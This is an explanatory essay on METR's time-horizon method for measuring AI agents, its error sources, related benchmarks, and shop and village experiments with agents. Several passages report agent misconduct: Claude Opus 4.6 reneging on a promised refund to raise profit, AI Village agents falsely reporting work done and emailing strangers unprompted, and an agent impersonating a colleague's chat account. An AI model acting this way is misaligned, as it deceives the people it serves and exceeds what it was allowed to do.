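Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. A nine-minute task is to fix an error in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute one is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make software for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. METR turns the results into a time horizon in four steps:

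1. Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, do each task as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, so a single slow person has less influence than in an ordinary average.)
2. Each model, inside a harness that gives it tools, attempts every task about eight times. A program scores the attempts, and each one counts as a success or a failure.
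3. A computer fits an S-shaped curve to the results, giving the model's chance of success at each task length.
4. METR reads off the lengths at which the curve passes through 50% and 80%.

The curve has this formula:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length in human time, *h* is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which *p* is one half), and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same kind of curve but estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores. METR takes difficulty from the human times, so it can give its results in hours.

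Suppose an imaginary agent tries four tasks eight times each:

| Task length | Successes out of 8 | Observed rate | Fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 7 | 88% | 87% |
| 1 hour | 5 | 63% | 65% |
| 4 hours | 3 | 38% | 35% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 13% | 13% |

The values of *h* and *β* that make these 32 results most probable are *h* = 2 hours and *β* = 0.90. In a note on its modelling choices, METR gives the horizon for any success rate *p* as *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*). The agent's 80% horizon is therefore 2 hours × (1/4)^(1/0.90), or about 26 minutes. Its 99% horizon would be under a minute, but no task in the example is nearly that short. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons for a similar reason. It would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

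To get a doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line.

### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work unattended. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they look up fewer things and often write a piece of code in one go. An agent with a two-hour horizon might therefore finish a task that takes a person two hours in half an hour.

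A 50% success rate at a given task length partly reflects differences between tasks, as well as chance on each attempt. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about two hours and seventeen minutes, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models. All of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than a 50% success rate suggests.

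The human times also come from contractors who had never seen the code they were working on, so a task that takes a freelancer two hours may take much less time for someone who knows the project. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this familiarity matters with a small set of real changes to METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained that software. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted.

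METR agrees with part of Transformer's objection. It says an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI can automate all jobs, because most jobs draw on context, are outside software, involve other people, and have goals that no program can score.

### Estimates from March 2025 to November 2026

In the original paper, horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. A later version added newer models. The horizon doubled roughly every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). Horizons at 80% reliability were four to six times shorter but grew at almost the same rate.

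Kwa and colleagues also read some of the agents' failed attempts. In 12 of 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4, the agent kept repeating an action that didn't work. OpenAI's o1, a year later, did this in 2 of 32 failures, though it gave up too early in 16 of them. An agent that can recover from mistakes can finish a long task without getting nearly every step right, so some of the growth in horizons came from better recovery, not just from fewer mistakes.

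By the end of 2025 the best models were finishing many of the longest tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, expanded the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest.

The new suite left the doubling time since 2019 at about 196 days, because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. But it shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, and the one since 2024 from 109 to 89 days. METR added no new models, but on the new tasks its estimate for the late-2023 GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. A doubling time fitted to only a couple of years therefore depends a good deal on which tasks METR includes.

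In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 came close to exceeding what the suite could measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. Cotra writes that of 19 tasks METR thought would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. That left few tasks hard enough to measure the limit of its ability.

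| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

All but the last of these figures date from January. In March METR corrected a mistake in its fitting program, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

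Adding longer tasks to these tests is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over a million dollars, not including the cost of creating the tasks.

METR published results on a harder set of tasks that November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. The update also included more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on those that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI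 Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's report.

METR's doubling time of 3.6 months is much better evidence about the pace than any pair of estimates, such as the 27 hours and Opus 4.6's 12. Going from 12 to 27 hours in about nine months would mean one doubling every eight months, a sharp slowdown, but Opus 4.6's interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. If its true horizon was 5.3 hours, the doubling time is under four months. If it was 66, horizons have shrunk. The two estimates also come from different tasks.

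### Errors in the human times

The method depends on how long the tasks take people, which is known only roughly. The March 2026 note estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. METR had no valid human timing for 29% of the tasks in the January suite.

Random errors of this kind can inflate the measured horizons, because some tasks rank among the longest only because someone overestimated them. An agent may then get credit for a 16-hour task that really takes six. To estimate the effect, METR added random error to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about seven and a half. METR considers the adjustment very uncertain and can't rule out any reduction from zero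 to 60%. In a simpler test, it counted every task over eight hours as exactly eight, which lowered recent horizons by 10–15%.

Leaving out failed attempts biases the result in the other direction. In the original study, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, and METR used only the successes to calculate task lengths. If someone gives up after six hours, the task probably takes more than six hours. METR left out the failures because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task.

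In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, posted on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) included the failures that had been left out, and the horizons rose by 28–47%. The analysis also allowed for uncertainty in each human time. It found that an error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower all the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

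The doubling time is so robust because it isn't affected by errors that multiply every task length by the same factor. If METR's contractors all took twice as long as they should have, every horizon would be double its true value, but the doubling time would be the same.

An error that varies with task length is more serious. Kwa and colleagues found one when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, the checked subset of SWE-bench. Horizons there doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models of the same period on METR's own tasks. SWE-bench Verified uses estimates of how long each fix would take an engineer who already knows the code, and METR found that these were especially low for the easiest tasks. This made the weaker models' horizons too short and progress look faster.

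ErnestScribbler couldn't test for another error of this type. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and true progress would be faster than the chart shows. If METR overestimated the length of the longest tasks, true progress would be slower. Neither error would matter much for a trend that covers seven years and tasks ranging from seconds to hours, but either could distort a trend that covers only the last two years.

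### Errors from the curve

Even with perfect human times, the horizon would depend on how well the curve fits. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take one to two hours, yet had a 50% horizon of only 59 minutes. The model failed every task of two to four hours, which pulled the fitted curve below its actual results on shorter tasks. The critique also objects that only 14 samples fell in the range that mattered.

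When METR changed Opus 4.6's results to a perfect score on every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the changed results were strictly better than the real ones. The logistic curve for a strong model predicts almost no failures on easy tasks, so a few careless failures make the fitted curve shallower and the 50% horizon too long. Without those failures, the curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

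The mistake that METR corrected in March had a similar effect, because METR's program had penalised steep curves. METR also tried about ten other ways of fitting the data. The reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizon by up to 100%. Curves with the same steepness for every model predicted unseen results best.

Individual tasks can affect the estimated horizon as much as the type of curve does. Without the 15% or so of tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to just over seven, mainly because the model did very well on a few public machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of them, and METR thinks the drop just shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate. In its view, the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than any choice of analysis, often a factor of two in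 both directions. Nearly all the alternative estimates fell within the published intervals.

The estimated task length for a single new model is therefore quite weak evidence, and a reported jump from nine hours to twelve is almost no evidence of real improvement. But the growth from seconds in 2019 to many hours in 2026 is far too large for any of these problems to explain.

### Whether each doubling is equally hard

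In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of the time humans need for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models had solved it, and used a flexible curve to model how difficulty rises with human time.

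Tasks get harder for AI fairly steadily as they get longer, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty is almost flat. A 25-minute task is hardly any harder than a three-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart.

To check that the flexible curve wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian split the tasks into five groups, fitted the curve to four and predicted the results on the fifth. The flexible curve beat the version with a fixed rise in difficulty on all twelve of their measures. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as the versions of GPT-4. The two curves were nearly the same for the strongest AI models.

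This doesn't undermine the overall trend, which Nguyen and Fithian say they don't challenge. They also calculated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (*R*² = 0.996). METR's straight-line assumption smooths over the flat stretch, so its chart tracks ability well even where the hours are misleading.

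Nguyen and Fithian's finding that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks can be almost equally hard matters more for the future. The same could be true of 30-hour and 300-hour tasks, and horizons would then rise very quickly with little real improvement. Or difficulty could rise much more steeply past 30 hours, and horizons would stall. METR's old tasks end at about 30 hours, so we can't tell from them which is more likely.

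### From 27 hours to a working year

From 27 hours, a working month of 167 hours is 2.6 doublings away, and a working year of about 2,000 hours is 6.2. The table counts from November 2026:

| 50% horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | about 9 months (late summer 2027) | about 18 months (mid-2028) |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | about 22 months (autumn 2028) | about 43 months (mid-2030) |

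Kwa and colleagues chose a month as their target partly because new employees often start to be worth their pay after about that long. An agent that can finish month-long tasks might be able to pick up the context of a job as a new employee does. In 2025, their central estimate was that agents would reach that point in mid-2029, or in 2027 if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued.

The dates depend heavily on what someone wants the agent to do, but not much on the exact starting point. If the true horizon is 2.3 times shorter than 27 hours, every date in the table would be about four months later at the fast rate and eight months later at the slow one.

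An agent with a 50% horizon of one month still fails about half of month-long tasks. If 80% horizons stay four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, then at the fast rate the 80% horizon would reach a month seven to nine months after the 50% horizon does. The gap may be wider. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about a tenth of its 50% horizon, though METR thinks its method underestimates 80% horizons.

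The month in the table is also based on how long a newcomer would take. If an experienced insider works 5 to 18 times faster, as in METR's small test on its own software, a 27-hour horizon covers only about 1.5 to 5.4 hours of the insider's work. Closing that gap takes another 8 to 15 months. With these adjustments, an agent that can complete a month of an insider's work four times out of five would be roughly two to three years away at the fast rate, and four to five and a half years away at the slow one. This estimate is crude because it simply adds the delays, and the insider figure comes from one organisation's code. Still, the date for "month-long tasks" can shift by years depending on whether the month is a newcomer's or an insider's and how often the agent must succeed.

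The projections also depend on growth continuing at the same pace. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, written after the January revision, attributes the faster growth since 2024 to companies scaling up reinforcement learning from a low base. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets and can no longer grow faster than the rest. Tenfold growth a year means doubling every 3.6 months, so METR's November figure shows no sign of the slowdown yet. If growth does slow, the seven-month column is a reasonable guide to what would follow.

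It may become impossible to check whether the trend is continuing. Testing two people on each of 50 year-long tasks would take 200,000 hours of work and, at the same hourly cost as the 32-hour tasks, over $60 million. By the time the results came in, the models would be long out of date. METR or its successors will probably have to estimate how long people take on such tasks, and estimates are already the weakest part of the data. It is also unclear whether a single year-long task means much, because people usually divide a year's work among colleagues and change the plan as they go.

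Most importantly, the extrapolation assumes that progress on clean tasks carries over to ordinary work. METR's tasks have clear instructions, a definite end and an automatic score. Agents may exceed their measured horizons when a job is specified very precisely. Cotra mentions agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, though the results weren't perfect.

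Real work is usually less precise. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the surroundings change during the task or resources are limited. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at about the same rate on both and showed no sign of a plateau on the messier half. This is evidence for the extrapolation, but a program could score even the messier tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the horizons AI companies see in their own work are much shorter, and growing more slowly, than those measured in these tests.

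The growth rate matters more here than the present gap. If agents' horizons on messy work are five times shorter than on clean tasks but also double every 3.6 months, messy work stays about eight months behind. If they double only every seven months while horizons on clean tasks still double every 3.6, the ratio between the two doubles about every seven months, and METR's chart becomes a worse guide to ordinary work each year.

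## Tests on messier work and long assignments

Agents have improved at some kinds of office work about as fast as at programming, at least when the instructions are complete and graders know what a good result looks like. Few tests require an agent to decide for itself what is worth doing. Models do worse on those, and there are too few results to show a clear trend.

### Office tasks and freelance projects

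OSWorld, which researchers at the University of Hong Kong and other institutions published in April 2024, tests whether an agent can operate an ordinary computer. Its 369 tasks use real programs and include changing a browser setting and filling in a spreadsheet. The agent looks at screenshots, moves the mouse and types. A script then checks whether the resulting files and settings are correct.

The tasks are short, taking people a median of about 112 seconds according to *Where's my ten minute AGI?*. People get about 72% right. When the benchmark launched, the best model got 12% right. In March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 75% on a corrected version, slightly above the human figure. That September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported further gains in computer use.

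OSWorld is messy only because real screens are cluttered and an agent can click in the wrong place. GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, is closer to paid professional work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, based on their own work in 44 occupations. The tasks include producing legal briefs, engineering designs and nursing care plans, and a typical one takes a person about seven hours. Other members of the same occupation then compare the model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which.

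On GDPval, GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of spring 2024, matched or beat the human expert in 12% of comparisons. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model when GDPval came out, did so in 48%, and GPT-5.4 reached 83% in March 2026. Each task is a single delivery with the relevant files attached and requirements that don't change partway through, so the 83% score doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 could do 83% of the experts' jobs. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI cut the instructions to less than half their length, which left the model to work out more of the context itself. The grading is also partly subjective, since two experts agreed only about 71% of the time.

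The Remote Labor Index, from the data company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, is much harder. It has 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, including architectural plans, product animations and small video games. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work in place of the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%. By early 2026 the best score was ten projects, or about 4%. Many deliveries were unfinished or of poor quality, and some files wouldn't open. Developers have released several generations of stronger models since then, so these scores are evidence of the early pace, not of what agents can do now.

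The odds of success, meaning the number of successes per failure, are better than percentages for comparing pace, because going from 2% to 4% is a much bigger change than going from 50% to 52%. A success rate of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. On the S-shaped curve that METR uses, if the time horizon doubles at regular intervals, the odds also double at regular intervals.

| Benchmark | Grader | Early score | Score in early 2026 | Time for the odds to double |
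|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | A script | 12% (April 2024) | 75% | 5.2 months |
| GDPval | Professionals who don't know which work is the model's | 12% (model of May 2024) | 83% | 4.3 months |
| Remote Labor Index | People judging as a client would | 2.5% (October 2025) | About 4% | About 5 months |

Agents' scores on OSWorld and GDPval rose at nearly the same pace, even though a script grades OSWorld and people grade GDPval. This is evidence against the idea that agents improve quickly only where a program can check the answer. Scores on the Remote Labor Index seem to have risen at a similar pace from a much lower start, but that estimate depends on four additional successes out of 240 projects, which could easily be luck.

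All three benchmarks leave out much of what makes work messy. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that tasks in real workplaces are connected to other tasks, that goals change as people work, and that colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good. Lee adds that we also struggle to judge human workers in those situations. This makes it hard to benchmark an AI model against a manager, for example.

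### Time horizons outside software

In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR applied its time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks. Models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, mathematics contests and programming, and those horizons were doubling every two to six months. On computer-use benchmarks (OSWorld and the web tasks of WebArena), horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. At four months per doubling, a fiftyfold gap (5.6 doublings) puts computer use just under two years behind.

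For OSWorld, METR had only overall scores, so it assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as it does on METR's own tasks (*β* = 0.6). Rearranging the formula for the S-shaped curve then gives the horizon:

*h* = *t* × (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(1/*β*)

If every OSWorld task took the median 112 seconds, the first score of 12% would mean a horizon of about 4 seconds and GPT-5.4's 75% would mean about 12 minutes, a doubling roughly every three months. The estimate is crude because the tasks vary in length and 4 seconds is far shorter than a typical task. Horizons on METR's own tasks passed 12 minutes around the middle of 2024, so the lag in computer use was still a little under two years in March 2026.

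Some of the early gap also came from trouble using a mouse, which has little to do with planning or judgement. OSWorld found that inaccurate clicks accounted for 75% of the failures it examined. An agent that can't click accurately will appear incompetent at any task that requires clicking, and may improve suddenly once it can.

METR found no area in which progress was clearly slowing, though self-driving improved much more slowly than the rest. But METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same field, because developers can train on similar tasks when a benchmark is cheap to run and score, as nearly all are. Researchers may also tend to write benchmarks for things that models are about to learn. METR notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the US, depend on skills that these benchmarks mostly don't test.

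For some kinds of work, a time horizon may not make sense. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job hardly predicted whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. Models answered questions about hour-long videos almost as well as those about short ones. Extrapolating from one-hour tasks to one-year tasks only works if difficulty for the agent rises predictably with task length, and METR could confirm this for only some of the benchmarks.

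### When people judge the whole result

In programming, automatic tests and human reviewers can grade the same work. In August 2025 METR published a study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but METR's reviewers judged that the maintainers, the people responsible for the projects, could not accept any of the code as it stood. Some of it lacked documentation or tests of its own, and some was hard to read.

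The agent was still useful. METR estimated that someone would need 26 minutes on average to fix the code that passed the tests, about a third of the time a person took to do a whole task. An employer might be happy with that, but an agent working alone for months would build each new piece on earlier code that nobody had fixed.

In a larger comparison in March 2026, METR had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems. They would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests. Their acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic score. It also rose more slowly, with a difference of 9.6 points a year, though METR is less sure of this finding than of the gap in scores. If it is right, automatic tests overstate how fast agents are improving as well as how good they are.

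The comparison was somewhat unfair to the agents, because they had only one attempt, while a human programmer whose code gets rejected usually reads the comments and tries again. Some of the maintainers' complaints were also about house style, which an agent could probably learn from a page of instructions.

### Tasks that call for judgement

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks with no answer key. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers graded the designs. This is close to the open-ended part of research, since the model has to work out what is worth measuring and whether the test would measure it.

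Press summaries of the result seem to conflict. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. Its *Media Monitor* (2026) adds that some newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, were what METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) makes the narrower claim that none of the designs was good enough for METR to use.

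The two findings are compatible if the bar is lower than METR's standard for adopting a test. On this reading, the best models now produce designs of roughly acceptable quality, but METR still has no reason to run them.

Going from clearly below the bar to borderline above it in a year is real progress on work that no program can check. But this progress is hard to turn into a forecast because nobody knows how far apart those grades are, or how far above the bar a design must be before METR would use it. Faisal also reports that there are only a few judgement tasks and most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates.

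In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Because experts disagree about the answers to philosophical questions, *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains ratings of objections to arguments instead of ratings of conclusions. For example, people who disagree about utilitarianism can often agree that a particular objection to it is confused. Raters scored each of the 951 objections from 0 to 1 for qualities such as strength, clarity and how central its target is. METR used the dataset in its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) and Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026).

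One of the arguments in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts:

1. Aunt Dahlia thinks that Bertie ought, morally, to marry Madeline.
2. Everything she believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought to marry her.

One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The three raters scored the strength of this objection at 0, 0 and 0.1, because the first premise only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes. The moral claim is in the second premise, which says that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. Claude Opus 4 scored the objection at 0.9. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without thinking very much.

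They also found that models with better general abilities did better on the dataset, but that letting a model reason at length before answering usually didn't help. The first result supports the view that general progress carries over to judgement. The second is a reason not to extrapolate from mathematics, where long reasoning made an enormous difference. Both results come from 2025 models. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 objections, so a model's score mostly measures how well it agrees with one philosopher.

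A model can be much better at hard technical work than at deciding what matters. In the spring, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

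### How long runs go wrong

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) looks at where failures begin. In one example, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply.

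The agent made its fatal mistake early and never checked it. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. The first error typically came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the agents received information that contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

This helps explain why a long assignment is harder than the same amount of work split into short tasks. If an agent makes a false assumption in a one-hour task, that task fails and the next one starts afresh. In a year-long task, the agent may write the assumption into its notes and rely on it for months. Wang and colleagues judged that going back to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, because in most of the others the agent would have followed the same bad plan again.

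These numbers are approximate. Claude annotated the runs, with one copy reading each, and rated its confidence as high for fewer than half. Many of the runs came from older systems, and some ended because a content filter crashed the program. METR read its agents' failed attempts and found that newer models recover from mistakes more often. If that continues, early errors will matter less.

### An agent in charge of a shop

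In February 2025, Andon Labs published the first version of Vending-Bench, in which an AI agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. The agent starts with $500, pays a small daily fee and decides what to stock and what to charge. No single decision is hard, but a run can take more than 20 million tokens.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the most money in the original tests, ending with an average of about $2,200 over five runs. A person who tried it once ended with $844. But Claude's worst run ended with less money than it started with. Every model had runs that failed, for reasons including misread delivery schedules, forgotten orders and repeated loops. In one run, Claude mistakenly treated the business as closed, then tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. The failures didn't generally happen when the model's context window filled up, so a larger window alone wouldn't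 have prevented them.

Anthropic and Andon Labs then set up a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for an experiment called Project Vend. For about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop, which consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payments. Under its instructions, it owned the business, was to make a profit by stocking popular products, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, email suppliers, keep notes, change prices and chat with customers. Andon Labs staff did the physical work.

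Claude was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and it refused to order dangerous items. But it was bad at making money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claude only said it would keep the request in mind. Employees asked for tungsten cubes, and Claude sold them at a loss. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic staff, who were nearly all of its customers. When someone pointed this out, Claude said it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again a few days later.

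At the end of March, Claude described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next day it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff reminded it that it was a language model, it sent several alarmed emails to the company's security team. It then attributed the episode to an April Fool's joke, though nobody had planned one, and resumed normal operation.

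In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models (Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5) ran the shop with much better tools. They had a system for tracking customers and stock, could see what each item had cost, and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. The shop opened branches in New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to enforce discipline, but this helped much less because that agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

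The newer models were still easy to exploit. They considered a contract to buy onions later at a fixed price, until an employee pointed out that US law bans onion futures. When Anthropic put a machine in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*, reporters persuaded the agent to give away its stock, including a PlayStation, and it lost more than $1,000 in a few weeks. Agents built on language models learn to help the person they are talking to, but running a shop often requires refusing what customers ask for.

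Performance in the simulation kept improving too. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished the simulated year with about $3,800 on Vending-Bench 2, which also starts with $500. A few months later, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could make about $63,000. Opus 4.6 earned some of its money dishonestly. For example, it promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay. It followed its instruction to maximise the balance but not the unstated limits that most owners would take for granted. A better profit score is therefore only partial evidence that an agent can handle a vague goal.

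In Project Vend, a shop run by an AI agent went from losing money to usually making some in well under a year, an encouraging sign of how quickly a clumsy agent can become passable. But the model, the tools and the procedures all changed, and Anthropic gave much of the credit to the procedures. People worked those out by watching the agent fail, then wrote them into the system. The result is better evidence that people can make an agent useful this way than that the next model could work out the procedures for an unfamiliar business by itself.

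### Broad goals and single runs

The AI Village, which the nonprofit Sage has run since April 2025, gives agents even less structure. Several models from different companies each have their own computer, share a group chat and work on a common goal while the public watches online. The first goal was to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as possible. The agents set up a fundraising page and a social media account, and raised about $2,000 in a month. Their next goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. Twenty-three people came to a park in San Francisco, and the agents needed human help to hold the event.

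The agents often got stuck on things a new office worker would handle easily, such as sharing a document with the right permissions. They also reported doing work they hadn't done. While planning the event, they spent a lot of time looking for a list of 93 contacts that one of them had made up. Later models used their computers more competently, but this also let them do more things they shouldn't have. In December 2025, agents with the goal of doing acts of kindness sent unsolicited thank-you emails to well-known programmers, some of whom were furious. Sage then told the agents to stop emailing people who hadn't contacted them first.

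Trials like these have the vagueness and slow feedback that benchmarks leave out, but each consists of one run or only a few. At the usual 95% confidence level, one success rules out only true success rates below 5%, and one failure rules out only rates above 95%. In Vending-Bench, the same Claude model did very well on average but lost money in its worst run, which shows how misleading one attempt can be. People also help in ways that are hard to count, such as carrying boxes, answering questions or reminding the agent of something it wrote earlier, as happened at Andon Market.

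Trends are also hard to measure with trials this long. A fair comparison would test each new model several times with the same shop, customers and amount of help. Doing twenty one-year runs at once would require twenty shops. A simulation makes this affordable, but its customers and suppliers behave only in ways its designers thought of.

Single runs are much better at showing that something can happen. Before Project Vend, few people would have listed false memories among the risks of having an AI run a shop. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) similarly describes incidents in 2026 in which agents took long courses of unauthorised action that nobody had planned.

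## What companies that use agents have measured

Companies that use agents every day can learn from far more attempts than Project Vend or the AI Village had, and the people who set the tasks need the results. But nobody keeps the tasks the same from month to month, which weakens the companies' records. The most detailed records cover researchers at AI companies. The agents these researchers use have improved quickly, but they started well below the level that benchmark horizons would suggest.

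### OpenAI's own researchers

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can do clearly specified research work with a person in charge, including work that would take a skilled researcher several days. It presented its evidence in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), which analyses how the company's researchers use coding agents.

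METR times people on its tasks, but OpenAI had no human times because people delegate tasks to avoid doing them. It instead grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need, and an AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which were probably vaguer than the rest, so the success rates cover the work that was easier to check.

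Success rates generally rose between January and July, but researchers intervened at least once in over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks.

A second report in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", used an updated method. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents finished a delegated task without anyone stepping in:

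| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | Time for the odds to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 4.6 months |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 3.8 months |

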